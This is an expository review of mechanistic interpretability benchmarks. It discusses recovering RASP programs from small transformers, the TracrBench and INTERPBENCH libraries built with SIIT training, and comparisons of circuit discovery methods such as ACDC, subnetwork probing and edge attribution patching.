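The link between generalising and decompiling partly results from how Huang and colleagues measure success. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a network that breaks down after 50 may behave too erratically for any short program to match. They tested this with six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once layer normalisation was linear. So some networks do a task well on short inputs even though this method can't find a short program that matches them.

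The method also can't substitute a program that happens to do the task, because it can only cut down and simplify what is in the network's weights. For example, after 1,400 training steps, a network for copying distinct tokens was right on 99.9% of inputs up to 50 tokens, 99.2% of those with 51 to 100, and 81% of those with 101 to 150. A correct copying program would have agreed with this network on about 93% of inputs, enough to count as a success. But the method found no program for it, because it failed with linear layer normalisation. The method did find a program for the same network once training had finished.

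Huang and colleagues call their results the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement simple RASP programs. Compared with earlier work, this seems right. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained transformers with those of their RASP programs, but Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) point out in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* that the patterns for reversal matched only partly. Friedman and colleagues extracted programs from trained networks, but they had constrained those networks to learn only programs.

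"Simple" is the weaker part of the claim, because it refers to the number of lines. The sorting program has five lines, but its table covers 150 numbers and so has at least 22,500 entries. One nine-line copying program combines three tokens, each with 16 possible values, into a variable with at least 4,096 dimensions. A Select then compares this variable with itself, which takes a table of more than 16 million entries.

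Pruning also shows only that the remaining parts are enough to reproduce the outputs. If the original network used two heads for the same job, pruning can remove one of them. In their summary on the ICML conference page, Huang and colleagues write that "some Transformers" implement simple RASP programs, which fits the results better than the general claim.

### Small networks and simple tasks

One objection is that programs are easiest to find in networks like these. Each has at most four layers and learned a single task, and many of the tasks have well-known RASP solutions. Huang and colleagues limit the result to small models and simple tasks. They think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied, but suggest that it may contain such programs for particular tasks. Their main reason is that language models have induction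 heads, but these are only one mechanism, and Huang and colleagues haven't tried the method on a language model. Their results therefore support using a library as a stand-in for small networks trained on one task much more than as a stand-in for GPT-2.

Even small networks often fail to learn a short program when one exists. Zavoral and colleagues trained transformers with one layer and one head to copy strings of a's and b's, to flip them (change each a to b and each b to a), and to reverse them. In RASP, copying and flipping each take a single Map, and reversing takes three lines. The training strings had 31 to 40 letters in some runs and 21 to 30 in others.

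The networks were nearly perfect on strings within the training range but failed almost as soon as strings got longer. When copying or flipping these longer strings, they usually wrote the correct letters but stopped too early. Networks trained only to copy or only to flip could mostly handle strings shorter than those in training, whereas reversal failed on both shorter and longer strings. Reversal may have needed a larger network, since Weiss and colleagues' program for it takes two layers.

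In a variant of the experiment, Zavoral and colleagues padded every target output to 70 tokens, so the training answers, which had 31 to 40 letters, came with 30 to 39 padding tokens. A 10-letter answer needs 60 padding tokens, but the networks often stopped at a padding length seen in training, which gives a total of at most 49 tokens. Besides copying, they had learned how long each part of the output usually is.

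So training won't necessarily find a short RASP program, even when one exists. But the RASP programs in this comparison also solve an easier problem than the trained networks do. A RASP program returns the whole output at once, with one element for each input element, so it doesn't need a rule for when to stop. The trained networks write one token at a time and have to keep track of their place in the input. An induction head can do this when all tokens differ, because each token then has only one successor. In a string of a's and b's, the last letter written gives almost no information about the current place. Huang and colleagues found the same difference: their networks learned to copy distinct tokens at all lengths, but the best network for random strings of two symbols copied none of the longest ones correctly.

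### Finding programs from examples alone

Jiang and colleagues search for C-RASP programs without training a network. For each language, they generate 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 letters, use 80% for the search and keep 20% for testing. The search makes one small random change at a time, such as replacing "and" with "or", and scores each program $P$ by

$$E(P) = 1000 \cdot \text{errors} + 200 \cdot \text{unused rules} + 100 \cdot \text{size}.$$

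The search uses simulated annealing. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and it accepts one that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ mostly falls over 100,000 steps, so early on the search can pass through worse programs to reach better ones.

With a limit of 300 seconds, the search found programs that made no errors on either set of strings for 13 of 18 languages, and none of these took much more than 90 seconds. One of the 13 is the language of strings with some number of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's. The worst result was 93%, for the language of strings that contain at least one a. A program for that language needs only one count and one comparison, but the search didn't find it. On four languages that C-RASP can't express, including PARITY, the programs got between 76% and 83% of the search examples right.

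A perfect score on 200 test strings doesn't prove that a program is correct, so Jiang and colleagues pair the search with their automatic checker, as they do when shortening known programs. They also use this pairing when someone can specify only part of the task. The search must then fit the examples and accept only strings that the specification allows. This succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages within the time limit.

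Jiang and colleagues consider their search competitive with training transformers, which took them up to 49 minutes per task and often gave poor results. On brackets nested at most two deep, their transformer reached 82.5% accuracy at the lengths it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head that reached 100% on the same language at all lengths up to 150. The two groups may have measured accuracy differently, but better training would probably have raised the 82.5%.

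In any case, the search sees only strings and labels, so its programs are not evidence about what happens inside a trained transformer.

### What would count as the known answer

A recovered program and the network it came from would make a good library entry, because the weights come from ordinary training. But the program's output may differ from the network's on up to one input in ten. The pruning algorithm is also adapted from a circuit discovery method by Li and Janson, so scoring another discovery method against its results would partly measure whether the two methods agree. Circuits that people find by hand have a similar problem.

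A library could store the pruned network instead of the original. Its removed connections carry only constants and its layer normalisation is linear, so the pruned program describes it exactly, at least until someone replaces the program's tables with named operations. The drawback is that pruning has already removed the surplus parts that a discovery method would have to rule out in an ordinary network.

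The entry would also have to record where each operation takes place. The ten networks that Huang and colleagues trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. The program alone is enough to judge an explanation in words, while scoring circuit discovery also requires knowing which head carries out which line. The published programs give this in comments.

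Synthesised programs have the opposite problem, since they are exact but come without a network. Yang and Chiang's construction can supply the network, and the program is then the known answer, as with Tracr. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a program of depth $k$ needs $k$ layers and at most two residual-stream directions per variable, plus a constant number. Jiang and colleagues' program for balanced brackets has ten variables and a depth of two, because one count is nested inside another, so two layers and a little over 20 directions should be enough.

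The task descriptions would still need checking. As printed, Jiang and colleagues' program for strings with at least one a counts the b's instead, and their program for strings with at least as many a's as b's reverses the comparison. These may be misprints, but the checker couldn't catch such a mistake if the reference program had it too.

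## What the libraries contain and what a test on them shows

Researchers can already test interpretability methods on two downloadable libraries, *TracrBench* and *INTERPBENCH*. A good score on either means little until we know which mechanisms its networks contain and how many are distinct.

### Half the tasks in TracrBench need no attention

The programs in *TracrBench* range from a few RASP operations to 43, but their size doesn't show how many different mechanisms they contain. The 101 task descriptions that Thurnherr and Scheurer publish are more useful for that, because a reader can sort them by what each output element depends on.

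- In 43 tasks, it depends only on the input element at the same position. Examples are taking the absolute value and testing for primes.
- In 9 tasks, it also depends on the position's index, or on nothing else. An example is setting every third element to zero.
- In 49 tasks, it depends on other positions, so the network needs at least one attention head.

These counts come from the descriptions, not the code, so a program may contain a head that its task doesn't require. Two descriptions are also ambiguous. "Alternates elements with their indices" needs no attention if every second position shows its index, but it does if the output has to include every element and its index. The divisibility task could apply to each number or to the whole sequence, and it counts as element-wise here because *INTERPBENCH* describes it that way.

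The first two groups contain 52 tasks, nine of which are trigonometric or hyperbolic functions. Tracr can compile each of the 52 into a single feed-forward layer that holds a lookup table. When it does, the networks for cosine and cube root differ only in the table's entries. For circuit discovery, all of these networks have the same correct answer, the feed-forward layer. They are more useful for testing a method that explains networks in words, because the method has to identify a different function each time.

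The 49 tasks that need attention also overlap. Three seem to be the same task, counting how often each element occurs, and two require finding the median. In ten others, the main step is to fetch a neighbouring element and then move it, compare it or do arithmetic with it.

### How INTERPBENCH puts a known circuit into a trained network

Gupta and colleagues built *INTERPBENCH* because compiled networks, with their many zeros and separate directions, are a poor basis for tuning methods meant for trained networks. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) starts from a randomly initialised transformer and assigns each component of a compiled circuit to one of the transformer's components. During training, it swaps in activations from other inputs and penalises the network if a swap inside the circuit doesn't have the same effect as in the compiled network, or if a swap outside the circuit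 changes the output.

Suppose a circuit adds three numbers in two steps. One component computes $a+b$ and another adds $c$, so the input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. On the input (5, 0, 1), the first component computes 5. If we copy its activity from this run into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output should become 5 + 3 = 8. If we instead copy the activity of a component outside the circuit, the output should stay at 6.

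Training therefore has three losses,

$$L_{\text{behaviour}}, \quad L_{\text{circuit}}, \quad L_{\text{strict}},$$

for ordinary outputs, swaps inside the circuit and swaps outside it. Geiger and colleagues had already trained networks with the first two. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit then often affected the output, and added the third to prevent this. For their first 16 models, they trained each network until it passed every swap test on the validation data, which usually took between one and eight hours on one graphics card.

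The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most compiled ones, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Their weights also look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. For one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each network's weight distribution diverged from that of an ordinarily trained one, and got 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network.

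*INTERPBENCH* has 85 models made from RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from *TracrBench*. One of the GPT-4 tasks appears twice in the published lists, which leaves 84 different tasks. Sorting their descriptions as before gives the following counts.

| Source of the tasks | Element-wise | Uses the index | Needs attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TracrBench*, published descriptions | 43 | 9 | 49 | 101 |
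| *INTERPBENCH*, from *TracrBench* | 41 | 3 | 15 | 59 |
| *INTERPBENCH*, from GPT-4 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 25 |

About three quarters of the tasks that *INTERPBENCH* takes from *TracrBench* can be computed without attention. Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they chose these 59 tasks from the 121 available, so a task's absence isn't evidence that SIIT fails on it. But the selection leaves out some of the more demanding tasks, including sorting, finding the median and testing for palindromes.

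For the 86th model, Gupta and colleagues hand-wrote a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for indirect object identification. One step detects a repeated name, another passes this name on, and the last raises the scores of all names except that one. They then used SIIT to train a six-layer transformer to follow this circuit. The small network has this circuit by design, whether or not GPT-2 works this way.

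### How many circuits a larger library adds

Gupta and colleagues had 16 models from RASP programs when they published their comparison of discovery methods, and they added the other 69 later. By the same count, 47 of these 69 need no attention. The library grew to five times its size, but the number of tasks that need attention rose only from 7 to 28. One of the 28 is an earlier task with longer inputs.

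The 84 circuits contain 163 components, about two per circuit, and 120 of them are feed-forward layers. In a network with one layer and four heads, finding a circuit that consists of just the feed-forward layer means picking one component out of five, and doing this correctly forty times tells us little more than doing it once.

Half of the original 16 models seem to have one-component circuits like this. Gupta and colleagues report the range of effects that a circuit's components have on the output, and for eight models the lowest and highest values are identical under three kinds of intervention. That is what we would expect if the circuit has only one component. The tasks also fit this reading, since they include classifying emojis as positive or negative, checking whether a word has an odd number of letters, and reversing the letters in a word, which a lookup table can do because each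 word is one token.

Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso also reviewed these tasks in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024). They write that some don't work as intended and others are "pure memorization". They consider five of the 16 the most robust, and none of the eight apparent one-component models is among them. Garriga-Alonso also worked on *INTERPBENCH*, so the review isn't independent.

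Both libraries also have larger gaps. Each model does a single task, so a discovery method never has to separate one circuit from another. Nearly every task comes with only one algorithm. The tasks involve almost no recall of facts, apart from a few small associations such as the emoji labels. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a network's activity into separate features, because their models have too few features for the results to mean much.

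### ACDC against subnetwork probing

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on their first 16 models.

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement barely changes the result.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) puts a mask on each component and uses gradient descent to close as many masks as possible without changing the output.
- Edgewise SP does the same with connections instead of components.
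- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, without actually replacing it.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the original activity and the replacement.

Each method ranks connections, and a threshold determines how many of them are included in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored the whole ranking by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

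| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

An effect size of 0.74 means that a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn SP score 74% of the time. ACDC is clearly better than SP on *INTERPBENCH*, whereas the two did about equally well when Conmy and colleagues compared them in 2023, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand.

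Gupta and colleagues name the Mann–Whitney test, but their published p-value of 0.0004 matches the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With 16 scores per method and an effect size of 0.74, the Mann–Whitney test would give a p-value of about 0.02. The Wilcoxon test is the better choice here because it compares the methods model by model, while the Mann–Whitney test ignores that both methods ran on the same models.

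The more serious problem is that the test treats the 16 models as independent cases. If the eight apparent one-component circuits counted as a single case, nine cases would be left. The lowest possible p-value, for a method that did better on all nine, would then be $2/2^9 \approx 0.004$. This correction is probably too strict, because networks with the same circuit can still have different weights. On the model that checks for odd word lengths, ACDC did worse than every method except EAP, although the circuit seems to be a single feed-forward layer, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

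Part of SP's disadvantage may also come from the scoring. SP selects components, but the score measures connections, so Gupta and colleagues count a connection as selected whenever SP selects both of its ends. If SP correctly selects two components that aren't connected in the program, this rule counts a false connection against it. Edgewise SP doesn't have this problem, and its effect size against ACDC is close to even. The comparison supports ACDC over SP for finding connections, but it's weaker evidence that SP picks the wrong components.

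### What a failure on a library shows

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so they recommend *TracrBench* for testing methods. They don't recommend it for developing them, since a method developed on such simple weights may not work on anything else. Gupta and colleagues call *INTERPBENCH* a "worst-case analysis" and argue that methods that can't find its circuits won't give faithful results on the largest language models.

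Both arguments imply that a method that fails on the library will also fail on real models. "Worst case" is a confusing name for this rule, because the library's networks are meant to be the easy case. The rule depends on the library being easier than real models in every respect that matters to the method. If its networks are unusual in a way that breaks the method, the failure may have nothing to do with language models.

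Gupta and colleagues found something unusual of this kind. When they inspected their networks, the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained them until every swap test succeeded. They suggest that this is why SP and EAP did badly. To see how it could happen, suppose that a component's activity $x$ affects the output through a steep step,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}}.$$

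If the activity is 0 on the original input and 1 on the replacement, actually swapping them changes the output from almost 0 to almost 1. EAP estimates this change by multiplying the change in activity by the gradient at the original input. The curve is nearly flat there, with a gradient of about 0.001, so the estimate is about 0.001. Integrated gradients average the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, which gives 0.998, close to the actual change, because some of the points lie on the steep part of the curve.

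This fits the results, since EAP did far worse than ACDC while EAP with integrated gradients did about as well. But small gradients can't fully explain SP's results, because edgewise SP also learns by gradient descent and came close to ACDC.

The problem can be even worse in compiled networks. In the counting network from the section on Tracr, the output of the feed-forward layer that turns the head's averages into counts is completely flat around 1/3 and 1/2 and changes only in a narrow ramp between them. The gradient at 1/3 is zero, so EAP would estimate that the head has no effect on the count. Integrated gradients would also miss the effect if none of the sampled points fell on the ramp. A gradient-based method could work well on a trained network, whose response is smoother, and still fail on a compiled one. This contradicts Thurnherr and Scheurer's argument, at least for such methods.

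The failure is still relevant to language models, because their components can also be in flat regions, though we don't know how often. Gupta and colleagues also note that earlier research had raised problems with EAP's kind of estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy found in 2023 that attribution patching does better than ACDC, the opposite of the result on *INTERPBENCH*, but they used circuits that people had found by hand as the correct answers. We can't tell from the two rankings alone whether those circuits misled them or the small gradients misled Gupta and colleagues.

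When a method fails a test, it is sensible to look for the cause before rejecting the method. If EAP fails on a network with ordinary gradients and a known circuit, that is strong evidence against it, but if it fails only where gradients vanish, the result shows that it shouldn't be used under that condition.

### What a success shows

A success on this test is hard to interpret because a very simple method would also do well. This method replaces one component's activity at a time with its activity on another input, and assigns the component to the circuit if the output changes more than 10% of the time. It would classify every component correctly in 15 of the 16 models, because in those models every component in the circuit changed the output at least 13% of the time and no component outside it did so more than 9% of the time.

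The same rule would find little of the published circuit in GPT-2 small, where three quarters of the components changed the output at most 2.4% of the time. The clear separation in *INTERPBENCH* results from SIIT, which penalises networks that lack it. SIIT may also give ACDC an advantage, because ACDC tests connections with interventions similar to those SIIT uses in training.

The exception among the 16 models is the network that returns its input unchanged. At least one component of its official circuit has no measurable effect on the output. A discovery method loses points for leaving this component out, just as it does for leaving out idle operations in random programs.

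### When the true circuit fails the usual check

A library could also help researchers decide how to test a proposed circuit. The true circuits in *INTERPBENCH* should pass the usual test of faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues ran this test by setting every component outside the circuit to its average activity.

| Model | Accuracy with only the circuit active |
|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are x | 0% |
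| Opening minus closing brackets, as fractions | 53% |
| Return the input unchanged | 63% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 83% |
| Classify tokens by frequency | 95% |
| Classify emojis | 100% |

Only two of the 16 models kept full accuracy. The test is stricter for the two models that return decimal numbers, because an output counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. But the first model in the table, whose correct outputs all lie between 0 and 1, was right only 84% of the time even when Gupta and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.25.

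They consider two explanations. One is that setting many components to their averages at once may put the network into a state it never reaches on real inputs, so that even a true circuit stops working. The other is that the circuits are "not entirely true", which they raise because setting some components outside the circuits to zero also affects the output. In the bracket model, half of the components outside the circuit changed the output at least 75% of the time when set to zero.

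The two explanations are compatible. SIIT trains a network to keep giving the right output when an outside component's activity is replaced with its activity on another input, and for the first 16 models it replaced only one component at a time. It never trained the networks to work with activity set to an average or zero, or with many components changed at once. An outside component can therefore carry no information about the input and still contribute a constant signal that the rest of the network relies on.

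The library's circuits are correct when tested by swapping in activations from other inputs, because SIIT trained the networks to meet that standard. The library can therefore show that tests using averages or zeros disagree with tests using swaps, but not that swaps are the right test, since Gupta and colleagues used them to define the correct circuits.

### Several circuits in one network

Anders and Garriga-Alonso worked on the first gap, that each network does only one task. They wanted several circuits to run through the same feed-forward layer, so that single neurons might take part in unrelated tasks. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are common in language models and are one reason people use sparse autoencoders.

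They designed circuits for four tasks by hand.

- Decide at each position whether the brackets so far are balanced.
- Decide whether there are more opening than closing brackets.
- Remove a letter if it repeats the one before it.
- Remove a letter if it has occurred anywhere earlier.

The researchers first trained a separate network for each circuit to check that a transformer could implement it. They then combined circuits in one network and started each input with a token that identifies the task. One attention head reads this token. The circuits may share feed-forward layers but use separate heads.

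When a swap changes the task, for example by replacing the token for a bracket task with the one for a letter task, the new task's program receives tokens it has no rule for, so there is no correct output to train on. Anders and Garriga-Alonso solved this by replacing each unknown token with a random one from the new task's vocabulary.

The bracket task also needed special training data. Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a network could be right about 99% of the time by always outputting "not balanced". The training data therefore included many added balanced strings, along with strings that break only one of the two rules for balance, such as strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but a closing bracket too early.

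They changed SIIT in two ways that Gupta and colleagues later adopted for the 69 additional models. The original version updated the weights separately for each of the three losses, whereas the new version adds the losses together and makes a single update. The new version also swaps several outside components at once, choosing each with a probability of 50%. If training swapped only one at a time, two outside heads could hold copies of the same information, and the network could use whichever copy was intact. Swapping random groups makes such a backup much less useful.

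Anders and Garriga-Alonso published the trained networks but ran out of time to check whether their neurons are polysemantic. Tasks that share a layer don't necessarily share neurons, because the network could reserve some neurons for brackets and others for letters. They didn't force the tasks to share neurons because they wanted any sharing to come from training. Four small tasks may also put little pressure on the network to share neurons. They suggest combining many more tasks or narrowing the residual stream.

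They point out another problem with testing sparse autoencoders on these networks. If an autoencoder doesn't find the expected features, either it has failed or SIIT has stored the information in a different form, since SIIT controls which component holds a variable but not how the component represents it. Compiled networks don't have this problem because Tracr labels every direction.

### Several algorithms for one task

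If a library has only one algorithm per task, an explanation method can succeed without using the network's internals. For example, if the outputs are sorted, the most common sorting algorithm for transformers would often be the right answer. Including networks that do the same task in different ways prevents this, because the outputs then don't show which algorithm a network uses.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva built such a set from the six programs described earlier, which check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They assembled these programs from routines in Gupta and colleagues' code. They then used SIIT to train 100 networks for each program. The networks have 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads, and 32 to 2,048 dimensions in the residual stream. All 600 are at least 96% accurate.

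They used the networks to test congruity, a measure that should show whether two networks run the same algorithm, even if no one has worked out what the algorithm is.

1. Take two networks, A and B, and draw another network that runs the same program as A.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn A's internal activity into that of each of the other two.
3. Score 1 if A is at least as close to its own variant as to B, and 0 otherwise.
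4. Do the same starting from B, add the two scores, and repeat with new variants.

If $s$ is the average of the summed scores, which lies between 0 and 2, then

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |s - 1|.$$

When A and B run the same program, A is closer to its own variant than to B about half the time, so $s$ and congruity are both about 1. When the programs are very different, each network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, so $s$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

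Networks that run the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the two programs that look for repeats. If networks were usually closer to their own variants for every pair of programs, these averages mean that a network was closer to its own variant in about 79% of comparisons within the sorting group and in more than 99% across the groups. The 0.43 average may include comparisons of a sorting program with itself. If so, the average between different sorting programs is lower.

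This is good evidence that congruity can detect large differences between algorithms that produce the same outputs. Intermediate congruity values are harder to interpret. The four sorting programs all sort the list and differ only in how they check the result, so congruity may measure how much computation two programs share. That is useful, but it isn't the same as measuring whether they use the same algorithm. Six programs for one task are also too few to set a threshold for treating two algorithms as the same on another task.

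Sun and Toneva then applied congruity to language models that do indirect object identification. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. But people had identified those circuits by analysing the models, so this comparison checks congruity against another method's results rather than a known answer.
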